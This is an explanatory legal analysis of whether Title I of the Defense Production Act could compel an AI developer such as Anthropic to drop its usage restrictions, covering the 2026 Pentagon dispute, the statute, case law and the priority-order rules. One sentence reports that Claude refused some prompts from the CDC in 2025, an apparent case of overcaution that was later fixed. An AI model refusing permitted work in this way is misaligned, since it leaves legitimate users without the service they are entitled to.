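# Whether Title I of the Defense Production Act can compel AI developers

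## The Defense Production Act and the Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a United States law that lets the president steer private industry toward national defense needs. Title I, its first part, lets the government require firms to accept its orders, put those orders ahead of other work, and direct where goods and services go. Federal agencies regularly use it to buy military supplies, and the first Trump administration and the Biden administration both used it during the COVID-19 pandemic. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, because the company would not let the military use Claude without limits. He then punished the company by other means. It is still an open question whether the Act could have forced Anthropic to allow unlimited military use.

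### What the Act contains

Congress passed the Act in September 1950, in the first months of the Korean War, so that the Truman administration could meet the war's industrial and economic demands. The original law had seven titles. Four of them let the president requisition property, set ceilings on prices and wages, settle labor disputes and control credit, according to *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin, 2025), a Congressional Research Service analyst's testimony to a House subcommittee. Congress let those four, Titles II, IV, V and VI, lapse in 1953. Without Title II, the Act no longer holds a general power to take a company's property outright. Congress has kept the other three titles in force through dozens of renewals.

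Title I, which covers priorities and allocations, is the compulsory part of the act. It lets the president require a firm to perform a defense order before its other orders (the priority power), require a capable firm to accept such an order (compelled acceptance), and direct the distribution of materials, services and facilities (the allocation power). In April 2020, for example, the Department of Health and Human Services used Title I for a $489.4 million contract with General Motors to produce 30,000 ventilators.

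Under Title III, the president can offer loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments and subsidies to firms that will build capacity the country lacks, but no firm has to accept them.

Title VII contains the general provisions, including the definitions and the clause that makes most of the Act expire unless Congress renews it. It also lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies and demand information from them. The Biden administration used this information-gathering power on AI companies.

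The president usually delegates Title I powers. Under an executive order President Obama issued in 2012, the defense secretary determines in writing which military programs may use Title I, and the commerce secretary holds the authority over most industrial goods and services.

### What an AI developer sells and holds

An AI developer mostly sells access to its models. A customer sends text or files over a network to a model running in a data center, gets a response, and pays for the use. Businesses usually do this through an application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another. The customer never receives the model itself and agrees to usage restrictions, which are contract terms that forbid certain uses.

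An order under the Act might target a developer's model weights, computing capacity, or researchers and engineers, or only its service. The developer keeps the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Whoever holds them can run the model or alter it. Training and running a large model also takes enormous computing capacity, much of which developers rent. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic's, as Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, and both are major Pentagon contractors. The researchers and engineers know how to train, test and correct the model.

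Anthropic's work for the Pentagon differed from the usual pattern. The fullest account of it is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a lawsuit that Anthropic later brought. Since March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security users, through partner companies' platforms. Once Anthropic hands a model to the department or a prime contractor, it cannot see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Changing the deployed model's behavior requires training a replacement, which the department and outside cloud providers test before approving it for operations.

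Anthropic's limits on Claude differ in what it would take to remove them. The usage policy for military work is purely contractual, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it. The training that shapes Claude's responses is part of the model itself, and the commercial version also runs with safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, which changing the contract alone would not have solved.

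### From the January memorandum to the February ban

The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's usage restrictions for some time. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for military users was already looser than its commercial one, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that fire without human involvement. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses."

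On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made this general policy in a memorandum on AI strategy. The memorandum required the department to add "any lawful use" language to every contract through which it buys AI services within 180 days, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), an analysis by a law professor at the University of Minnesota.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop two, on autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later summarized his reasons. Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things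 possible that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would offer little protection. He also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say at all. Hegseth told Amodei that he would not let a company dictate the terms on which the military makes operational decisions, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). That is a serious concern for a military buyer, whatever one thinks of the two restrictions. But Claude was then the only model used in the military's most sensitive work, and a defense official told Axios that "we need them and we need them now."

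The two men met on Tuesday, February 24. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, then gave it until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of military systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. On Thursday, Amodei replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" grant the access the department wanted.

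Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on Friday, President Trump announced on social media that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and a ban that went further than the designation, barring any company doing business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban covered Amazon and Google. Endrias and Rozenshtein concluded that the administration had "apparently dropped" the threat to use the Act.

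The change of course is hard to explain on the merits. An order under the Act would have assumed that the military could not do without Claude, but Trump was now writing, "We don't need it, we don't want it." The Pentagon also still had some interest in a deal. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and the next morning Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language, saying "we are very close here."

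### The designation in court

Anthropic sued in two courts, because the designation rested on two statutes, and the courts disagreed. On August 27, 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims, held the designation and the ban to be unlawful retaliation for its public criticism, and granted a permanent injunction. On September 25 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court was still pending on November 20, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

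Much of the disagreement is about what a supply chain risk is. Under 10 U.S.C. 3252, the statute before the California court, it is the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. In a four-page memorandum, the government's entire written rationale, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later backed away from this claim, since Anthropic has no access to a model once the military has deployed it. In Judge Rita Lin's view, the threat to use the Defense Production Act also weakened the government's case, because treating Anthropic as essential to national security was hard to reconcile with calling it a potential saboteur.

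The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, does not mention an adversary in the definition that the Washington judges had to apply. The majority read the definition's verbs, including "manipulate" and "deny," as requiring no bad motive. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical commentary by CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, quotes the majority as asking "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*." Judge Karen Henderson objected in dissent that any contractor willing and able to enforce usage restrictions the Pentagon finds unreasonable would then count as a risk. If the majority's reading survives, the Pentagon can put heavy pressure on a developer over its contract terms without using the Defense Production Act, but it cannot obtain a supplier's model by excluding the supplier.

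### Which power Hegseth had in mind

The first reports of the threat did not say which title of the Act Hegseth meant to use. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) described a threat to use the software even if the company did not agree. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote of giving the military more authority over Anthropic's products. Axios came closest, describing the Act as a power to make companies accept and prioritize particular contracts, which matches Title I, though Axios did not name it. Heck's account does not settle the matter either, because in it Hegseth speaks of designating Anthropic as essential to national security, and Title I's main provision, 50 U.S.C. 4511, requires no such designation.

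The day after the meeting, Rozenshtein inferred from the reporting that Hegseth was "likely threatening Title I," and called this an enormous escalation from the Biden administration's reporting requirements under Title VII. He later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, but the inference does not depend on siding with the company. Only Title I can make an unwilling company supply something, since Title III offers money that firms can decline and Title VII's information-gathering power yields reports and records.

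As of early December 2026, no Title I order to an AI developer appears to have become public since then. In June, the government instead imposed export controls on Anthropic's newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, and the company said it would disable both for all customers, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. So no court has had a Title I order of this kind to review, and the law has to be worked out from the statute, the regulations and older cases.

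It is unclear what an order would have required Anthropic to do. In Heck's account, Hegseth wanted the existing service without the usage restrictions. The senior official who spoke to Axios wanted to force Anthropic to adapt the model itself to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards. Anthropic could meet the first demand by signing a different contract, but the second might well require retraining, which means training the model further to change its weights and therefore its behavior.

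Whether Title I can compel an AI developer therefore depends on three questions. What does Title I let the president require? Does it cover AI, given that Congress wrote the law with factories and raw materials in mind? If so, which demands on a developer does it support: faster delivery of a service the company already sells, the same service without its usage restrictions, or a model the company has never made and does not want to make?

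## What section 4511(a) allows the president to require

Section 4511(a) has two numbered clauses. Clause (1) lets the president require firms to accept defense orders and put them ahead of other work. Clause (2) lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. The wording has changed little since 1950. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, Congress added provisions on livestock and meat in 1951 and 1952, struck them in 1953, and in 1991 added "services" to the things the president can allocate.

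The division matters in a dispute like Anthropic's because Congress worded the two powers differently. Clause (1) lets the president make a firm accept an order "for the purpose of assuring such priority," but it does not mention conditions. Clause (2) lets him allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks fit, but it does not mention contracts. The Pentagon wanted a contract with Anthropic on the Pentagon's terms, and neither clause plainly lets the government both force a contract and dictate its terms.

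### The priority power

Under the priority power, work on a defense order "shall take priority over performance under any other contract or order." If a factory's schedule is full, it fills the government's order first and its other customers wait. Rozenshtein calls this "queue-jumping." In his example for an AI developer, the Pentagon's requests to Claude would be handled before other customers' requests, but the Pentagon would get the same product they do. He regards this use as well established because the government already places priority orders for software and IT services.

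Section 4511(a) covers contracts that the president "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense." Because the test is the president's own judgment, a court would have little basis for second-guessing whether the Pentagon needed a particular contract. "Appropriate" is also a lower bar than "necessary," so an order that is merely useful can qualify. Congress did not require a war, an emergency or a shortage. A military contract falls squarely within the statutory definition of "national defense."

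The main check at this stage is within the executive branch. Obama's 2012 order authorizes the defense secretary to approve military programs, so Hegseth would have been approving his own request.

Agencies routinely use the priority power by placing rated orders, which carry an official priority rating and which suppliers must normally accept and schedule first. The Defense Department rates about 300,000 orders a year, according to *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker 2021), a policy brief by a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court. Baker thinks one reason for the large number is that the Act is a convenient way to speed up ordinary federal procurement, which is cumbersome.

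Civilian agencies place rated orders too. Levin told Congress that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued 515 rated orders and contracts in about three months after a series of hurricanes in 2017, for work such as building housing and restoring electricity. Baker lists other uses, including preparations for the 2009 flu pandemic, flood defenses around New Orleans and the FBI's Terrorist Screening Center. In 2003, the government gave its highest priority rating to an order for GPS receivers for British forces in Iraq. Orders like these seldom reach court.

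Congress excluded only "contracts of employment" from clause (1), so the government cannot use the priority power to make an engineer take a job at the Pentagon or stay at Anthropic. It can still affect her work indirectly, because a company that has to fill a defense order has to assign people to it. But if those people resigned, the government could not use clause (1) to bring them back. This is a weakness when an order depends on a few specialists, as an order to alter a large AI model would.

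The exclusion for employment contracts does not appear in clause (2), which lets the president allocate "services," so someone might argue that he could assign individual workers under that clause. But it would be odd for Congress to protect employment contracts in only one half of a sentence.

### Compelled acceptance

Clause (1) also lets the president "require acceptance and performance of such contracts or orders" by any firm he finds capable of the work. The stated purpose of this power is to assure the priority that the first part of the clause creates. Without it, a supplier could avoid giving an order priority by refusing the order.

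On a narrow reading of that purpose, the president can force a firm to accept an order only to stop it from favoring its other customers. The power would then apply only if the firm already does this kind of work and would rather fill other orders that compete for the same capacity. If the firm has never sold what the government wants, there is no competing order to displace, and forcing it to accept would create a new kind of supply instead of giving the government priority access to an existing one.

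The government can reasonably answer that an order can't receive priority if a firm turns it down, so every forced acceptance helps to assure priority, whatever the firm's reason for refusing. The order also takes priority over "any other contract or order," not just orders for the same product, so a car maker required to build ventilators would have to put them ahead of its cars. But this reading gives the words about purpose almost no effect, and courts usually try to give every phrase in a statute some effect.

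Anthropic could also have pointed out that it was already supplying Claude and objected to the Pentagon's new terms. It did not refuse because other customers were ahead in line, so forcing it to accept would have settled a disagreement about terms and had little to do with priority.

Baker raises a more basic doubt about whether clause (1) covers new contracts at all. The clause begins with "performance under contracts or orders," and "under" could imply that a contract already exists. The word "acceptance" suggests otherwise, since a firm does not need to accept a contract it has already signed. But Baker thinks one could still read the clause as covering only new orders under existing contracts.

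That reading seems strained, and FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security appear to think firms must accept new contracts. It would also have given Anthropic only partial protection in February 2026, because the company already had an agreement with the Pentagon. Orders under that agreement would presumably have included the usage restrictions the Pentagon had accepted.

#### Which power acceptance belongs with

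Rozenshtein sorts the powers differently, separating the power to put some orders ahead of others from "compelled contracting and allocation", because the latter go much further. This fairly ranks how heavily each power burdens a company, but it is a doubtful reading of section 4511(a), because Congress put the power to require acceptance of contracts in clause (1) and tied it to priority.

The executive branch has also tended to follow the text. Obama's 2012 order delegates the power "to require acceptance and priority performance of contracts," pairing the two requirements as Congress did. The Commerce Department's rules for Title I, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, cover allocation in a separate subpart with its own rule on mandatory acceptance. That suggests the department regards an allocation order as binding independently of clause (1).

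Because section 4511(a) treats acceptance and allocation as separate powers, it is harder for the government to combine them into a power to make a company produce something new on terms it rejects. If they were a single power, the government could argue that it may force a firm into a contract and attach whatever conditions it likes. But the president may force a firm to accept a contract only to give that contract priority over others, and clause (1) gives the president no express say over its other terms. An allocation order can carry conditions, but it must allocate something, which ordinarily means deciding who gets how much of it.

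#### Who is capable

The president can force orders on "any person he finds to be capable of their performance," and "person" includes companies. The president decides who is capable, and section 4511 contains no test for it. "Capable" refers to ability, so a firm cannot claim to be incapable because it disapproves of the work.

Congress used more specific language in 50 U.S.C. 82, which lets the president in wartime order ships or war material of a kind "usually produced or capable of being produced" by the firm (official text on govinfo). The firm must comply, and the order therefore takes precedence over others. Section 4511(a) instead starts with priority and compels firms to accept orders to secure that priority. Congress evidently knew how to write a free-standing power to place compulsory orders, which supports the narrow reading of clause (1).

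The comparison with the wartime statute, however, helps the government on the meaning of "capable." That statute distinguishes what a firm usually produces from what it is capable of producing, so the word can cover goods a firm has never made. Another defense statute counts a plant as capable of producing an article "if it is then producing or furnishing" it, but section 4511(a) does not refer to present production. A president could find that Anthropic is capable of retraining Claude, and the company would struggle to deny it, since it regularly trains new versions. Its better argument would be that capability is only one of the requirements, and that the order must also serve to put defense work ahead of other work.

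### The allocation power

Clause (2) is broader. It lets the president direct where supplies and services go, "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary or appropriate. He does not have to place an order, find that someone can fill it, or find that anything is scarce. Baker calls the language "broad, if not breathtaking."

Even so, to "allocate" something means to share it out among the people who want it. During the Korean War, the government used the power to divide aluminum, copper and other critical materials between military and civilian production. A modern equivalent might be an order that reserves part of the country's chip-making or cloud computing capacity for the government. Baker suggested in 2021 that Title I could be used in ways like this.

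The rest of the 1950 Act also suggests that allocation is not a power to confiscate. *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, Bell's history for the U.S. Army, lists the power to requisition equipment separately from the power to allocate materials. Congress would hardly have needed a separate requisition title, which has since lapsed, if "allocate" already covered taking a company's property. Clause (2) is therefore a weak basis for seizing a copy of a developer's model weights, though it might support an order about which customers the developer must serve.

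Baker also asks whether the phrase "upon such conditions" would let a president override other laws. In April 2020, President Trump invoked the Act to press meatpacking plants to stay open during the pandemic, and it was unclear whether such an order could displace health and safety rules. Congress usually includes the phrase "notwithstanding any other law" when it wants a power to override other laws. Section 4511(a) has no such language, although the government could argue that an emergency power overrides other laws by its nature.

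#### How rarely presidents have allocated

The limits of this power are largely unknown because presidents have hardly used it. Baker found that the executive branch "appears not to have used this authority since the Korean War," apart from designating civilian aircraft for military use in an emergency. But in the 1960s, the Defense Department was still telling contractors that it held delegated power to allocate steel, copper, aluminum and nickel alloys, according to a footnote in *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation*, a 1976 decision on the Act by the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit. This doesn't prove that the department used the power, but the controls on metals may have continued for longer after the war than Baker's account implies.

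Accounts differ on how the government used these powers during the COVID-19 pandemic. Rozenshtein writes that both the Trump and Biden administrations used compelled contracting and allocation to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits. Baker, writing in April 2021, attributes the results mostly to priority orders and consultation with industry. He reports that the Trump administration prioritized contracts eighteen times in the second half of 2020 to get raw materials to the makers of vaccines and treatments, and that the Biden administration did something similar so that Merck could help make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Baker calls this "soft" allocation, because the government influences where scarce supplies go by choosing whose orders come first.

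The General Motors ventilator contract also fits the power over contracts better than the power over allocation. The Department of Health and Human Services was buying new machines from one company, not sharing out an existing stock. General Motors did not ordinarily make ventilators and worked with a company that did. Because General Motors cooperated, the contract does not prove that the government can force an unwilling firm to make a product it does not ordinarily make.

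Rozenshtein's and Baker's accounts conflict partly because Rozenshtein groups forced contracts with allocation orders. But the allocation power was available during the pandemic, since Trump's order of March 18, 2020 gave the health secretary both the priority and the allocation power over medical resources. Another order did the same for formula ingredients during the 2022 infant formula shortage, according to the text in the U.S. Code. Neither episode produced a court ruling on what "manner," "conditions" and "extent" mean. Baker thinks the clause is so broad that presidents may hesitate to use it.

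### The limit on controlling the civilian market

Under section 4511(b), the president may not use these powers to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" unless he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. He must also find that meeting the defense need any other way would disrupt normal civilian distribution badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship."

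The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a report on a pending bill, describes this limit as much wider. In its paraphrase, the president "may not use Title I authorities unless" he makes the findings. If that were right, the Pentagon could not have ordered Anthropic to do anything under Title I until the president found that Claude was scarce and that civilian users faced hardship.

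The paraphrase does not match the text. Subsection (b) applies when the government wants to control how a material reaches civilians in general, such as how much gasoline goes to filling stations. It does not apply when the military buys something for itself. The history supports this reading. Congress rewrote the subsection in 1953, as the Korean War was ending. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, the change kept the priority and allocation powers for defense production but generally ended them for the civilian market. *After the EPAA* (1981), a law journal article on the government's powers over oil, also lists allocating oil for defense separately from regulating its distribution to civilians.

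Subsection (c), which covers domestic energy supplies, is even better evidence. It requires the president to make findings before he can "require priority performance of contracts or orders" or control distribution in the marketplace. Congress could have required findings for every priority order in subsection (b) too, but it did not. Practice confirms this reading, because the Defense Department could hardly place 300,000 rated orders a year if each one needed a presidential finding of scarcity.

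Subsection (b) limits all "the powers granted in this section," so a president could not escape it by using priority orders to take over a civilian market. That could matter if he relied heavily on "soft" allocation. Baker describes the subsection as a limit on allocation, which is a smaller error in the other direction, and the Commerce Department also deals with it among its allocation rules.

The COVID-19 orders applied the limit as Congress wrote it. In his order of March 2020, Trump found that medical resources such as ventilators and protective equipment met the criteria of subsection (b). That finding was required because the order authorized the health secretary to control the distribution of those resources in the civilian market. Biden made the same finding for the pandemic.

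An order for the Pentagon's own use of Claude would need no such finding. An order deciding which businesses and members of the public could use Claude might need one, but this is uncertain because subsection (b) covers only a "material." When Congress added "services" to the allocation clause in 1991, it rewrote subsection (c) to mention services and facilities but left subsection (b) unchanged. If access to an AI model is a service and not a material, the president may be able to control its civilian distribution without making either finding. As written, the text protects buyers of copper more than buyers of services, though it is hard to believe that Congress intended this.

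One of the best-known uses of Title I came during California's energy crisis of 2000 and 2001, when the government directed energy sales to the state. Baker places those orders under subsection (c), which has its own purpose and its own findings. On his account, they are little evidence of what the president can do under subsection (a), although a defender of a broad compulsion power might cite them as a case in which the government made reluctant companies supply a customer.

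### What courts have said

Courts have had few chances to interpret Title I. Baker describes a "surprising lack of litigation," with most of the leading cases dating from the 1950s. The decision lawyers cite for the breadth of the priority power, *Eastern Air Lines*, arose from a dispute between two private companies.

Eastern had ordered nearly 100 jets from Douglas Aircraft, which later became part of McDonnell Douglas. Ninety of them arrived late, by a combined 7,426 days, and a jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million. McDonnell Douglas blamed the delays on the Vietnam War. Since the Korean War, airliners had carried the same general priority rating as military aircraft. As military orders surged, the Pentagon tried to remove the airliners' rating, and the aviation industry objected. The Pentagon backed down, but in return it expected manufacturers to informally give particular military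 orders priority. Officials would telephone a plant to ask for faster delivery and issue a formal directive if it refused.

The trial judge ruled that only delays caused by formal written orders could excuse McDonnell Douglas. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial. It held that the government could pursue its priorities by informal persuasion as well as by formal orders, and it described the Act as "a sweeping delegation of power," quoting a 1951 note in the Columbia Law Review. Congress had set no detailed procedure, and courts had accepted informal demands under the priority laws of both world wars. At the 1950 hearings on the Act, the commerce secretary had described its mandatory powers as a "big stick" to encourage voluntary cooperation.

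The opinion helps the government, but less than the word "sweeping" suggests. The suppliers were already making engines and landing gear, and the government wanted them to change the sequence of their work, which is the core of the priority power. The court was deciding who should pay for late airplanes. No supplier was asking it for protection from an order, and it did not have to decide whether the government could make a firm accept a contract or what conditions the government could attach to an allocation.

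*Eastern Air Lines* is relevant to threats like Hegseth's because it suggests that when a company gives in to a spoken demand backed by Title I, the demand can count as an order under the Act and excuse the company from its obligations to other customers. But the court was describing a demand that was "ultimately within the Government's power to enforce," so an informal threat does not let officials demand more than they could have ordered formally.

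The Fifth Circuit also addressed the 1952 steel seizure case, in which the Supreme Court rejected President Truman's takeover of the country's steel mills during a labor dispute. The court distinguished that case because Congress had refused in 1947 to give the president the power to seize plants, and the Defense Production Act had not implicitly restored it. A broad delegation can therefore still have limits, especially where Congress has considered a power and declined to grant it.

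The court found further support in the Act's declaration of policy as it then stood, which called for the "diversion of certain materials and facilities from civilian use." "Diversion" describes well what the priority and allocation powers do with existing output. The declaration also called for expanding production, but Congress pursued that goal through the financial incentives in Title III. The passage therefore supports a strong power to redirect industry more than it supports a power to make firms invent new products.

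#### An older case on allocation

The most useful precedent on the allocation power is *Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944), a U.S. Supreme Court case that predates the Act. A fuel oil dealer in Washington challenged an order under the Second War Powers Act, the World War II law whose language Congress partly reused in 1950. By its own count, the dealer had sold at least 181,000 gallons of oil without collecting ration coupons. The rationing agency barred it from receiving oil for resale for most of 1944, although it could keep serving its old customers if it handed over its customer list and invalid coupons. The dealer argued that a power to "allocate" did not include a power to suspend a business.

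The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the government. The Court reasoned that a dealer who ignored the quotas distributed a scarce fuel inefficiently and unfairly, so the government could send the fuel through someone else. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that the power to allocate would be "feeble power indeed" if it did not include this.

*L. P. Steuart & Bro., Inc. v. Bowles* could help the government, because the wartime clause in that case also let the president allocate "upon such conditions" as he deemed necessary or appropriate. The 1950 version, section 4511(a), is broader in one respect, because Congress left out the requirement that defense needs would cause a shortage. The Fifth Circuit also thought the Act appeared to give the president broader powers than he had during World War II.

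But the Supreme Court upheld the order because the dealer's violations had disrupted the distribution of fuel. If the agency had cut the dealer off "for reasons not relevant to allocation or efficient distribution," Douglas wrote, the case would have been quite different. The same reasoning could limit the conditions a president attaches under the current Act. A condition about how much computing capacity the military gets or how soon is plainly about allocation. A condition that Anthropic drop its ban on autonomous weapons is harder to classify. The government could argue that it has not really received a service that it cannot use for its missions. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions do not reduce the amount of Claude available to anyone, and that the government would be using a power over distribution to win a dispute about how Claude may be used.

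## How a priority order works, from rating to penalty

Section 4511(a) gives the president broad powers but doesn't set out the procedure for using them. That procedure is in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS), the Commerce Department's rules for Title I, at 15 C.F.R. Part 700. Most suppliers know the Act only through these rules. Federal agencies issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, according to a government audit cited in *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a client note from the law firm Haynes Boone.

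The rules matter to a dispute like Anthropic's because they let a supplier refuse some orders on grounds that do not appear in the statute, and because they give the Commerce Department, rather than the department that made the threat, the power to remove those grounds.

### Who can place a rated order

Obama's *Executive Order 13603* (2012) divides the president's Title I powers among six departments by type of resource. Agriculture has authority over food, Energy over energy, Health and Human Services over health resources, Transportation over civil transportation, and Defense over water. Commerce has authority over "all other materials, services, and facilities." AI fits none of the other categories, so an order to an AI developer would fall under Commerce's authority.

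The Pentagon therefore relies on other departments for most of its authority to place rated orders. The 2012 order directs each of the six departments to let other agencies rate orders for approved programs. Commerce has done this for a group of "Delegate Agencies," including the Pentagon. *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Covington, describes the 2012 order as a standing framework, not an emergency measure.

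As defense secretary, Hegseth could have approved a military program using Claude without asking anyone, provided it counted as military production or a directly related activity. If the program was on Commerce's approved list, his contracting staff could then have sent Anthropic a rated order. Once Commerce has authorized a rating, it generally has nothing more to do, according to *Special Priorities Assistance* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the rules.

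But Hegseth would have needed help from the commerce secretary or the president to force Anthropic to accept terms it had a right under the rules to refuse. If the rules allow a supplier to reject an order, only Commerce can direct the supplier to take it anyway. Commerce alone can issue allocation orders for the resources assigned to it, and directives that outrank every rated order.

This is a weak safeguard if the president supports the demand, because both secretaries answer to him and he can change the division of powers at any time. Trump did so twice in 2026. In March he let the energy secretary use some energy powers that had belonged to Commerce, and in September *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (White House, 2026) brought in the interior secretary as well. Commerce kept its authority over everything else. In June he also gave the defense secretary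 authority over voluntary agreements among companies (White House, 2026), but that authority comes from Title VII and does not compel anyone to take part.

The commerce secretary could also pass more of the power to the Pentagon without a new presidential order, because the 2012 order lets officials redelegate what they receive. That order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that received a priority order from the wrong department would have to base its objection on the statute or the published rules.

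### What a valid order contains

A rated order needs four things, according to CustomsMobile's *Authority*, a reproduction of the priority rules as they stood in May 2025:

- a priority rating, such as DO-A1
- a specific delivery date or dates
- the signature of someone authorized to place rated orders
- a statement that the order is certified for national defense use and that the supplier must follow the DPAS rules

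The rating has two parts. The first, DO or DX, is the level of priority. DX orders come before DO orders, which come before unrated orders. All DX orders rank equally, as do all DO orders. The second part identifies the program, such as A1 for military aircraft or A7 for defense electronics and communications equipment, and has no effect on priority.

A rated order must give a specific delivery date, and "immediately" or "as soon as possible" does not count. Many government contracts set no delivery dates and let the buyer order as needs arise, which is also how customers usually buy access to an AI model. Under such a contract, each purchase order must set its own date, and the order counts as rated from the day the supplier receives it. The buyer may not use a rating to get more than it needs, or to get it sooner than needed.

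Hegseth's threat on February 24 was not a rated order because it came with no rating, signature or certification. *Eastern Air Lines* suggests that a company that complies with such a demand might still be excused from liability to its other customers, but this does not imply that a company that refuses one has broken the DPAS rules.

A buyer can add a priority rating to an order it has already placed, and the supplier must give that order preference from the day the change arrives. The Pentagon could therefore have rated its existing orders for Claude and moved ahead of Anthropic's commercial customers without a new contract, but the existing terms would still have applied. The rule on amending rated orders deals with matters such as quantity, design, shipping destination and schedule, and contains nothing about a buyer rewriting the conditions of use.

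### Accepting or rejecting the order

A supplier must accept every rated order unless the rules provide otherwise. It has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order. If it rejects the order, it must give its reasons in writing. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days, but if he had handed Amodei a DO order at their meeting, the company would have had until March 17 to reply, or until March 10 for a DX order.

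The buyer can demand a much faster answer to an emergency order, within six hours if a hazard has already occurred or 12 hours if one is imminent. These deadlines are for emergency preparedness, such as hurricane response, and the Pentagon would have struggled to describe a disagreement over contract terms as a hazard.

#### When a supplier must say no

The rules require a supplier to reject a rated order if it cannot meet the delivery date, but it must then tell the buyer the earliest date it can meet and offer to accept the order for that date. It may not reject the order because it has already promised the capacity to unrated customers. It must also reject a DO order that would interfere with a DO or DX order it has already accepted, or a DX order that would interfere with an earlier DX order.

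This would matter if the Pentagon ordered a developer to retrain a model in one month and the work would take four. The developer could not reject the order for that reason alone and would have to offer delivery in four months.

#### When a supplier may say no

Section 700.13(c) lists five grounds on which a supplier may reject a rated order "unless otherwise directed by Commerce." The supplier must not discriminate among customers when it uses any of them.

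The ground for refusal most useful to an AI developer covers an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed." A company that sells access to a model could use it to refuse an order for something it has never sold, such as a version of the model retrained as the Pentagon wants. Rozenshtein thinks this ground partly supports the narrower reading of the statute, under which the government can redirect existing products but not demand new ones.

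The General Motors ventilator contract is poor evidence of how section 700.13(c) works, though it may look like a counterexample because General Motors did not ordinarily make ventilators. Ventilators are health resources, which fall under the Department of Health and Human Services, and Commerce's rules do not normally apply to them.

A supplier may also refuse a buyer who is "unwilling or unable to meet regularly established terms of sale or payment." Whether Anthropic's usage restrictions count as such terms is disputed. But the words "regularly established" give a company a stronger argument if its restrictions are old and apply to everyone than if it invents one after the order arrives. Anthropic had always barred the two uses at issue.

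A separate rule supports the same conclusion. Suppliers may not charge more for rated orders than for comparable unrated ones, or impose different terms on them. The rule protects the government from worse treatment than other buyers get, but does not entitle it to better terms. If Anthropic gave another customer Claude without the two restrictions, however, the company would find it much harder to refuse the Pentagon the same thing.

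The third ground lets a supplier reject a rated order for an item it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the amount, or the share of its production, that it sold in that time. This ground seems to fit well the unreleased models that AI developers often use internally. Selling a model, even to a few customers, reduces the protection.

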